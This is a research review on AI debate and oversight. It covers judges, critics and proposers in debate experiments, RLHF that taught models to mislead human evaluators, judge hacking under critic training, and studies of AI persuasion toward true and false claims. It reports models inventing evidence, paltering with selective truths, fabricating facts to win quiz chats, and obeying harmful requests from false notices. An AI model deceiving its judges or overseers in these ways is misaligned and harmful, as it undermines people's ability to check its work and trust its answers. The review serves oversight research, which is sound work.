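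A second consultant was not an effective substitute for a critic. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend a solution. Compared with using a single consultant, macro-F1 was about the same with the larger Qwen judge and 5.6 points lower with the smaller judge.

### When the judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help, one of which is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They compared two macro-F1 scores, one for the critic's decisions to agree or disagree and one for a judge who saw only the solution. The difference was close to zero in the two pairings where debate didn't help. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including those two.

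The other condition is that the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule. In the three pairings that benefited, judges did this in at least 88% of their correct verdicts in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. No person verified these labels, but small labelling errors could not explain such a large drop.

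In one successful debate, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. A judge who saw only the solution tried the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When a critic explained the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, made up a new test and found the error. In a failed debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the code handled n = 0 as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

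False acceptances and false rejections had different causes. Judges who accepted a wrong puzzle solution had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the solution followed it. On code, the weaker judges mostly repeated a debater's claims. Judges who rejected a correct solution had usually done some work but made a mistake in it. One judge imagined a bug that a line of the code ruled out, and so rejected a program that the proposer and the critic had both correctly called sound. Telling judges to be more sceptical may therefore reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections.

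The task also affects which false criticisms are easy to defend. Critics objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7% of all cases on the puzzles, compared with 3.0% to 10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a made-up violation of a puzzle's rule is hard to reconcile with several worked examples, whereas a mistaken account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge who cannot run it. Requiring critics to be specific therefore helps only if the judge can check the details they give.

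Even the judges that appeared to check may have relied mostly on the critic's verdict. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems may explain some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges also accepted wrong solutions at rates similar to their critics'. Critics endorsed about 27%, 22% and 51% of the wrong solutions, and judges in debate accepted 33%, 22% and 47%. If a judge follows its critic this closely, the wrong solutions it accepts will mostly be the ones whose flaws the critic misses. The critic and the proposer were also the same model in each pairing, so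 they may miss the same flaws.

Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either would matter without the other, and Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. They later added mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight pairings, five of which benefited from debate. One of those five benefits is doubtful. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 in consultancy and 0.746 in debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the critic apparently only undid the harm from the proposer's advocacy.

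The gain from adding a critic also depends on how well the judge does without one. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.69 in consultancy and 0.83 in debate. With simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose to 0.77 and its debate score to 0.85. With the 122B model as the judge instead, the scores were 0.81 and 0.84. The debate score barely changed, so most of the original 14-point gain came from the judge doing badly without a critic.

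### An objection to the measure

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that judges can score higher on macro-F1 by giving balanced verdicts, even if they are guessing. Suppose that half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. By the formula above, a judge who accepts half of the solutions scores 0.50, and one who accepts 90% scores 0.40 (the reader put it at 0.18). Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, macro-F1 could make debate look better than it is.

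Elasky and colleagues conceded the point and calculated how much it affected the scores. On code, the larger Qwen judge accepted 79% of solutions in debate and 86% in consultancy. A judge that accepted solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the change in acceptance rate explains only about one point of the 14-point gain. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is 0 for any judge who guesses, and found a statistically significant improvement in all five pairings that had benefited.

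The same reader said that a critic who may agree with the proposer is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol was not adversarial. They also had not trained any of the models to win.

Errors in the answer key can also look like errors by the judge. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the false acceptance rate to 90%, compared with 30% for a judge who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tasks. One task required a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its test was written for one date fewer. The debaters wrote correct programs, the judge accepted them, and the test marked them wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. Faulty tests like these could easily make it look as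 if the judge always gets a certain class of answers wrong.

### Training a proposer against people

The best-known evidence that training raises false acceptance comes from small models that are long out of date. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on human ratings. Asking people to rate every output is slow, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

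One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers had people assess each model's outputs from before and after training. The 35 freelancers who assessed the answers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 students who assessed the programs had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

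| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall, people approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate.

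Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each passage question had two possible answers, so the model must have defended the same false answer both times, with better arguments after training. How easy a false answer is to defend therefore depends on the speaker as well as on the answer.

The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with invented or selective evidence that was more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people usually tried. On one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test its evaluator wrote.

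Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, their wrong answers misled evaluators much less often, which suggests the flawed reward caused the problem. But the evaluators worked under tight time limits, and the study did not test whether experts or people with more time would have done better.

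### Training with a critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model as both proposer and critic at the same time. A judge voted eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem. The proposer's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was the share against it. Nobody told the model during training which solutions were correct.

A proposer trained without a critic learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. The judge's reasoning also deteriorated, shrinking from about 3,000 words per verdict to 500, even though the judge was not being trained. With a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

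| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They care more that accuracy stayed close to its peak afterwards only when there was a critic. On tasks where nobody knows the true answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

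These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge had gone from accepting wrong solutions to rejecting nearly everything. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. At 150 words the critic became more forceful and occasionally dominated, but the accuracy of the solutions did not fall.

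A 150-word limit makes some false answers easier to defend, because their flaws take more words than that to explain. Theorists were already worried about false answers that need a long refutation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, but they expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

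Instructions could not replace these limits. Trained critics behaved the same way whether they were instructed to confirm correct solutions and not mislead the judge, or to make the strongest case against the solution. Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, because it earned a reward only when the judge voted against the solution.

An alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this on problems with known answers, keeping the proposer fixed. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments may have changed those verdicts too rarely.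 A critic may therefore be able to identify a wrong solution and still fail to get the judge to reject it.

The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, although the proposer's replies were often aggressive too. The extra turn brought no benefit with the normal judge.

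### Which role gains the upper hand

In a parallel project, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the opposite bias persisted throughout training. That project also trained one model as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, but the problems were easier, the model could do less reasoning, and the critic spoke last. The critic learned to condemn solutions in strong language whether or not they were correct. In one version, it agreed with the proposer at first and attacked the solution only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A weak judge soon rejected many more correct solutions. A stronger judge also came to reject more of them, but more slowly. The project ran each set-up only once, so the speed of this change is uncertain.

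Whether a judge leans toward accepting or rejecting solutions thus seems to depend on which role training strengthens more. Judges accepted more wrong solutions when only the proposer learned, and rejected more correct ones when the critic could write at length or speak last. An error rate measured before training is little help in predicting which bias will appear, and the same judge could show either one under slightly different rules.

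A proposer can improve even when the judge is biased towards rejection. In the parallel project, the proposer's accuracy kept rising as the judge rejected more of its correct work, because training compared several attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 10% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones, correct attempts still earn more reward than average, so the proposer learns to produce them. Rejection becomes a serious problem when the judge rejects nearly everything, because correct and wrong attempts then earn almost the same reward, or when the correct answers it rejects are mainly of one kind.

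In 2026, a team at the research organisation Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way than training a model to see which role matters. They used a method called best-of-N, generating many outputs and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The team could then strengthen the proposer or the critic separately by selecting more strictly among its outputs.

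On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this drop. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a round of replies raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where the replies mainly helped the proposer win.

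Also selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference on average, though the team warns that its sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a follow-up analysis, many ordinary critiques were useful when the judge's scores were averaged across them, but picking the most damaging critique added little except on code with replies.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, in which early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. One possible explanation is that selecting the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts less pressure on the critic than a full training run does. A proposer that keeps learning has time to find flawed solutions that a fixed critic misses, but one that only picks from its existing solutions may never produce any.

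The average also doesn't show how results differed between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques did help, usually because they contained a specific input on which the program failed. In one published example, the program had to calculate how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. According to the critique, the program gave 6 for a centre with two arms, each one step long, when the right answer was 4. The judge then gave the program practically no chance of being correct. The program was wrong, but the critique's answer was wrong too. The first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average, so the right answer is 5.

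On another problem, selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy. The solution was also wrong, but even the best critique contained no input that showed this. With no real counterexample to select for, stricter selection could only favour critiques that sounded more damaging.

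## Research on persuading people of true and false claims

Without a critic, a judge has to tell true claims from false ones unaided. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how well people do this, in far larger samples than the debate experiments used. Few of these researchers had AI oversight in mind, but their work can show whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones when nobody argues back, and whether the answer depends on the claim.

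### Truth bias

In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch or listen to a speaker and say whether the speaker is lying, with no way to check the facts. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so they believed 53% of lies.

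Psychologists call this readiness to believe people "truth bias." Judges still believed truths 8 percentage points more often than lies. By comparison, the two imaginary judges in the introduction accepted true answers 50 points more often than false ones.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains the bias with truth-default theory. Most of what people hear is honest, so they believe it without considering whether it might be a lie. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive or a contradiction. Even then they tend to look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, a sign they can't look for in a chatbot.

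Believing statements by default works well when lies are rare, but nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the same data to examine the consequences of that choice. An overseer can't safely assume that lies are rare or that they are as common as truths, because training can change how often a system misleads without changing what the judge expects.

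Truth bias makes every falsehood easier to defend, so it doesn't by itself make one class of false answers easier to defend than another. To find a class that is easier to defend, researchers have to compare claims.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten two-choice quiz questions correctly. In the first experiment, 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz-takers knew the advice might not be helpful, but they were not allowed to search the web.

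People followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of the truth, because most people would have chosen the right answer anyway. A fairer test is how much the advice changed people's answers from what they would have chosen without it. The table includes a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and a partly different set of questions.

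| Persuader | Right answers without advice | After arguments for the right answer | After arguments for the wrong answer | Good advice multiplied the odds by | Bad advice divided the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. People working alone in the first experiment had odds of about 2.4. Claude's good advice roughly doubled the odds, to 4.7, and its bad advice roughly halved them, to 1.2. Odds are a better measure than percentage points because someone who is right 70% of the time has more room to get worse than to get better. By this measure, the truth had almost no advantage when Claude argued, a slight one when people did, and a disadvantage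 when DeepSeek did. These are averages over very different questions, so the small gaps between the last two columns may mean nothing.

Wrong answers were much harder to defend when people already knew the right one. Twelve of the 54 questions in the first experiment, including who wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*, were so easy that over 90% of people got them right on their own. When Liu, Salvi and colleagues left those out, Claude's success rate at persuading people of wrong answers rose from 46% to 50%. This implies that it succeeded about 30% of the time on the easy questions, so knowing the answer protected people only partly.

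When the researchers repeated the analysis without the 18 forecasting questions, such as whether a share price would rise, Claude's success rate with wrong answers fell to 40%. That implies a rate of about 57% on the forecasts. This is weak evidence that wrong predictions are easier to defend, because nobody knew the right answers at the time and the researchers counted a prediction as right if it followed the recent trend. Some of the "wrong" answers that Claude defended may have been good forecasts.

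In the published chats, Claude defended answers that it knew to be wrong. To persuade one quiz-taker that Darwin's ship was not called the *Beagle*, it swapped two real ships, saying that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and Captain Cook on the *Beagle*. It told another that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation and, when asked for documents, described a monastery register that listed "Brother Luther". Both lies were close enough to the facts to sound familiar, and the quiz-takers could not look anything up.

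In a quiz experiment, Claude misled people more often than paid human persuaders did (46% against 35%). The hope that a model's false arguments would be easy to spot now seems weak, though it was reasonable after the 2023 debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was a much worse liar than the human consultants. However, the quiz persuaders only had to win a short chat about trivia, and the humans wrote far less than Claude (an average of 14 words per chat, compared with 70).

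### Explanations of a false verdict

A persuader can also tell people whether a claim is true and give a reason. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) tested how much the reason adds. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements. Each of 1,192 people rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise each rating after seeing the AI system's verdict. About half also saw an explanation.

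When the system called a false headline "true" without explaining why, people's belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points. Adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32, so about two-thirds of the combined effect came from people accepting the verdict without an explanation.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. But the quiz suggests the reason may be simpler. An honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thinks, so it leaves little room for the rating to change, while a deceptive one leaves much more. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it cannot distinguish between the two reasons.

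Some explanations in the study did not support the verdict even if every statement in them was true. For instance, one explanation for a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand was that it had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager, neither of which shows that it planned to expand. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the reasoning was invalid in this way, so false claims with a valid-looking argument were easier to defend. Deceptive explanations of false headlines worked slightly better on people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the headline.

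One of the study's published examples is mislabelled. The false explanation, that an aircraft's black box is black, is marked "honest", and the correct one, that it is bright orange, is marked "deceptive". If the experiment contained the same mistake, it counted people who believed the correct explanation as misled. This example does not affect the results above, which are for headlines.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

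In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories. The AI system had argued only against the theories, so nobody knew whether it would have been just as effective arguing for them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI system then argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The researchers accepted only people with ratings between 25 and 75, so belief had about as much room to rise as to fall, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one in the quiz.

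| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
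| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, the truth had no detectable advantage on average, but it did have one among the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. The newer models differed in whether they moved people further toward the theories or away from them. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model not in the table, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14 points.

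Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made its arguments for a theory almost two-thirds less persuasive but did not clearly weaken its arguments against one. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of these conversations in which the model did not try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have argued either side, the advantage of arguing for the truth shrank to about 3 points. So even when told to be accurate, a model willing to defend a false theory could do so nearly as well as it could refute one.

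The model did this by choosing which facts to mention. Most of GPT-4o's claims for the theories were accurate in all three experiments. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the first two versions of the model still raised belief by 11 or 12 points. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements paltering. It is a problem for any protocol that checks statements one at a time, such as the QuALITY debates, where software checked each quotation against the story, because every quotation can pass while the conclusion is false. In the table, Claude made the fewest false claims of the three newer models and raised belief the most, so there is no sign that more lying made these models more persuasive.

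The researchers sorted the theories into 18 topics. The gap in belief between people who heard arguments for a theory and people who heard arguments against it was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but only 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military site. These gaps show on which topics people's minds were easiest to change, but not which falsehoods are easiest to defend, because they combine the effects of arguing for and against a theory. A theory that an AI system can easily promote but hardly debunk could have the same gap as one for which the reverse is true. An overseer would need to know how far beliefs moved in each direction.

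### Persuasion by volume

If audiences can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, rewarding a system for persuading them does little to make it accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied the consequences in conversations between AI systems and 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They compared 19 models, several sets of instructions and several kinds of training, and used a fact-checking model to assess 466,769 of the systems' claims.

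The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the strongest predictor of persuasion. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to moral values. But this instruction also often lowered the share of claims that were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to provide information, compared with 78% otherwise.

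The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among at least twelve candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Across all settings, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

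Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that false ones helped. Training for persuasion may therefore reduce accuracy without favouring false claims, because a model that has to make many claims runs out of accurate ones and the audience doesn't mind.

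*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further. The systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and message length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

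How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was barely related to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. Asking judges to flag suspicious arguments would therefore probably help an overseer little, at least when no one points out the errors to the judges.

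### Questions with no right answer

In both of these political studies, the conclusions usually can't be true or false, even though the claims supporting them can be. Whether a government should raise a tax, for example, is partly a matter of values, so changing someone's mind about it doesn't necessarily lead them into error. We therefore can't use differences between issues to tell which false answers are easy to defend.

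The same limit applies to an Irish study of AI judges, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). The study used 15 appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States in which the human judges had disagreed. AI advocates of varying skill argued each side, and other models decided who was right. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports that all 20 model configurations were "measurably persuadable", meaning the advocate's skill affected the verdict.

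Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases because those are where arguments should matter most. They point out that a judge who never responds to a good argument is as bad as one who always sides with the best speaker. But without a right answer, we can't tell which of these judges a persuadable model is closer to, or whether skilled advocacy helps a bad case more than a good one. A model that sided with one party no matter who argued for it might be biased, or it might be right about the law. To test for answer-dependent error, the same design would need cases with known answers, and strong and weak advocates would have to argue both the correct and incorrect sides of each.

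*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also studies opinions, in a field experiment on hidden persuasion with 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views of universal basic income, but only when it could do so without arousing suspicion. This changed their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation changed views by 0.36, about ten times as much. The comparison favors the open conversation because the researchers measured opinions right after it, but the gap is still large.

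The comparison measures how much less persuasive a chatbot is when it hides its aim to persuade, not how well people spot a lie, so it is only modestly reassuring for oversight. A debater or consultant defending a false answer needs to hide that the answer is false, but not that it is trying to persuade, because persuading is its job. People in the open condition changed their minds even though the chatbot's aim was plain.

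### What changes when the judge is an overseer

An overseer can hear an opponent, but almost none of the people in these studies could. The closest substitute comes from Costello and colleagues, who gave everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory a second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the experiment with newer models, people who had heard arguments against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and most of the drop in their belief remained afterward.

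A debate would be a harder test, because nobody tells the judge which side to distrust. The researchers had told participants that the first system had probably misled them, and the correcting system could read the first one's instructions. In a debate, both sides accuse each other, and a dishonest debater can "correct" a true answer as confidently as an honest one corrects a lie. The experiment shows that people will give up a false belief when a source they have reason to trust explains the error, but it doesn't show that they would know which source to trust.

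In a one-sided conversation, 37 claims persuade people more than 12 do. In a debate, the honest side also has to decide which of the 37 to answer, and each rebuttal may take longer than the claim. Length limits like those Kenton and colleagues placed on critics would reduce that burden if they applied to both sides, but there is no reason to think they would make the remaining claims more accurate.

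Without an opponent, the judge is the only person who can object, and people may be reluctant to object to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model tried to change people's opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI system argued back less than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it, and they were persuaded more. In the quiz, about half of the people with a human persuader thought it was an AI system, but they followed its advice about as often as the rest. That comparison was small, but it suggests that the reluctance may matter less when a question has a right answer and people are paid for finding it.

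Overseers also judge the same system repeatedly, so they can learn from its mistakes. Over the ten quiz questions, people became less willing to follow Claude's wrong advice, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their trust in its correct advice barely changed. After a person had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice less often in general (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). There was no such drop with human persuaders, which suggests that the drop didn't occur just because people who resist one lie are harder to persuade. This defence depends on the system lying often, and about questions that the judge can answer. A system that lied only on a few questions beyond the judge's knowledge would earn trust on the others and be hard to catch.

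Finally, most of these judgements had low stakes. The quiz paid small bonuses, and participants didn't have to defend their beliefs to people they knew. Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard arguments against it, but rose by less than 9 points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it. Yet these three models had, on average, moved private belief about as far in each direction. (With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories anyway, the share fell by 20.8 points.) People seem to have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed.

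A judge who has to sign and explain a verdict might show the same care. But the posts were hypothetical, and supporting a conspiracy theory is more embarrassing than endorsing a subtly flawed proof. If fear of embarrassment explains the difference, public accountability would help judges reject falsehoods that are embarrassing to endorse but do little against other falsehoods, which an AI system seeking approval would have most reason to offer.

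## How to detect answer-dependent error

Most experiments so far compared protocols, and measured error rates for particular kinds of false answer only incidentally. An experiment to test how error rates differ between kinds of false answer can use the same judges and speakers, but researchers have to plan that comparison from the start.

Suppose researchers suspect that judges of lease disputes are too quick to believe that nothing else in a lease limits a clause. They write a rule for which answers count as claims that something is absent from the lease, and two people sort the answers by that rule before anyone sees a verdict. If they sorted the answers after seeing the verdicts, they could nearly always find a class on which the judges seemed to do badly. With 20 classes that don't really differ, at least one would look significantly worse than the rest about 64% of the time.

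Each question needs an argument for the correct answer and an argument for the incorrect one. The same system makes both, and different judges hear them, because a judge who has heard one argument will remember it when judging the other. Comparing the judges' verdicts shows whether the false answer is easy to defend or the question is hard. If the question is hard, judges will also doubt the correct answer.

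In debate, researchers also swap which side speaks first and which answer is labeled A, giving four versions of each debate. Averaging over all four cancels any preference the judge has for a position or a label. Without the swap, a preference for the first speaker can be mistaken for a property of the answer, as may have happened with the four detective stories that Liu and colleagues used.

The judge should give the same kind of verdict in the test as in real use. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent false notices, such as requests for payment, to five language models that could act on them. The models carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests in notices that they had just rated untrustworthy. Without the rating step, they carried out harmful requests 15 percentage points more often on average. The ratings therefore predicted the models' actions poorly,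 and asking for ratings changed those actions.

Asking judges whether they were misled can't replace measuring their errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, 49% of judges reported bias after debates with no manipulative style, compared with 49% to 61%, depending on the style, after debates in which one side used one.

### How many cases a class needs

Telling a 10% error rate from a 25% one takes about 97 cases in each class:

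n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Smaller differences need far more data. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 683 cases per class. Testing ten classes at once, with a correction for the ten comparisons, raises the original 97 cases per class to about 165.

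These cases should be different questions. If five judges hear each question and their verdicts have a correlation of, say, 0.3, the researchers need about 215 verdicts on 43 questions to learn as much as they would from 97 verdicts on separate questions. For the same reason, Recchia and colleagues calculated the intervals in *FindTheFlaws* by resampling whole questions with all their data, rather than single verdicts.

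Confidence intervals also guard against overconfidence in a good result. If judges err in 24 of 97 cases, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 17% to 34%. If they make no errors in 97 cases, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a study of AI judges, counts a test as showing bias only if it changes at least a set number of verdicts per 100 beyond chance, because "significance alone would call almost every test a bias." The typical 2026 language model failed six of twelve tests when this margin was 2 verdicts per 100, but only three when it was 10. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, preferably based on how much error would matter in training.

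### Discrimination and leaning

A class can have a high error rate because judges cannot tell its true answers from its false ones, or because they accept nearly every answer in it. Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which assumes that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of some strength. In this model, the strengths for correct and incorrect answers follow overlapping bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for correct answers. The judge accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than a threshold.

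Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the judge's threshold. A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting. If H is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and F is the share of incorrect ones, then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

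Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For a judge who accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ ≈ 1.53 and c ≈ −0.51.

The same judge might do differently on other classes. The figures below are invented.

| Answer class | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
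| "Nothing else in the lease limits this" | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| "This program has a bug" | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| "This was the right statistical test" | 78% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.51 |

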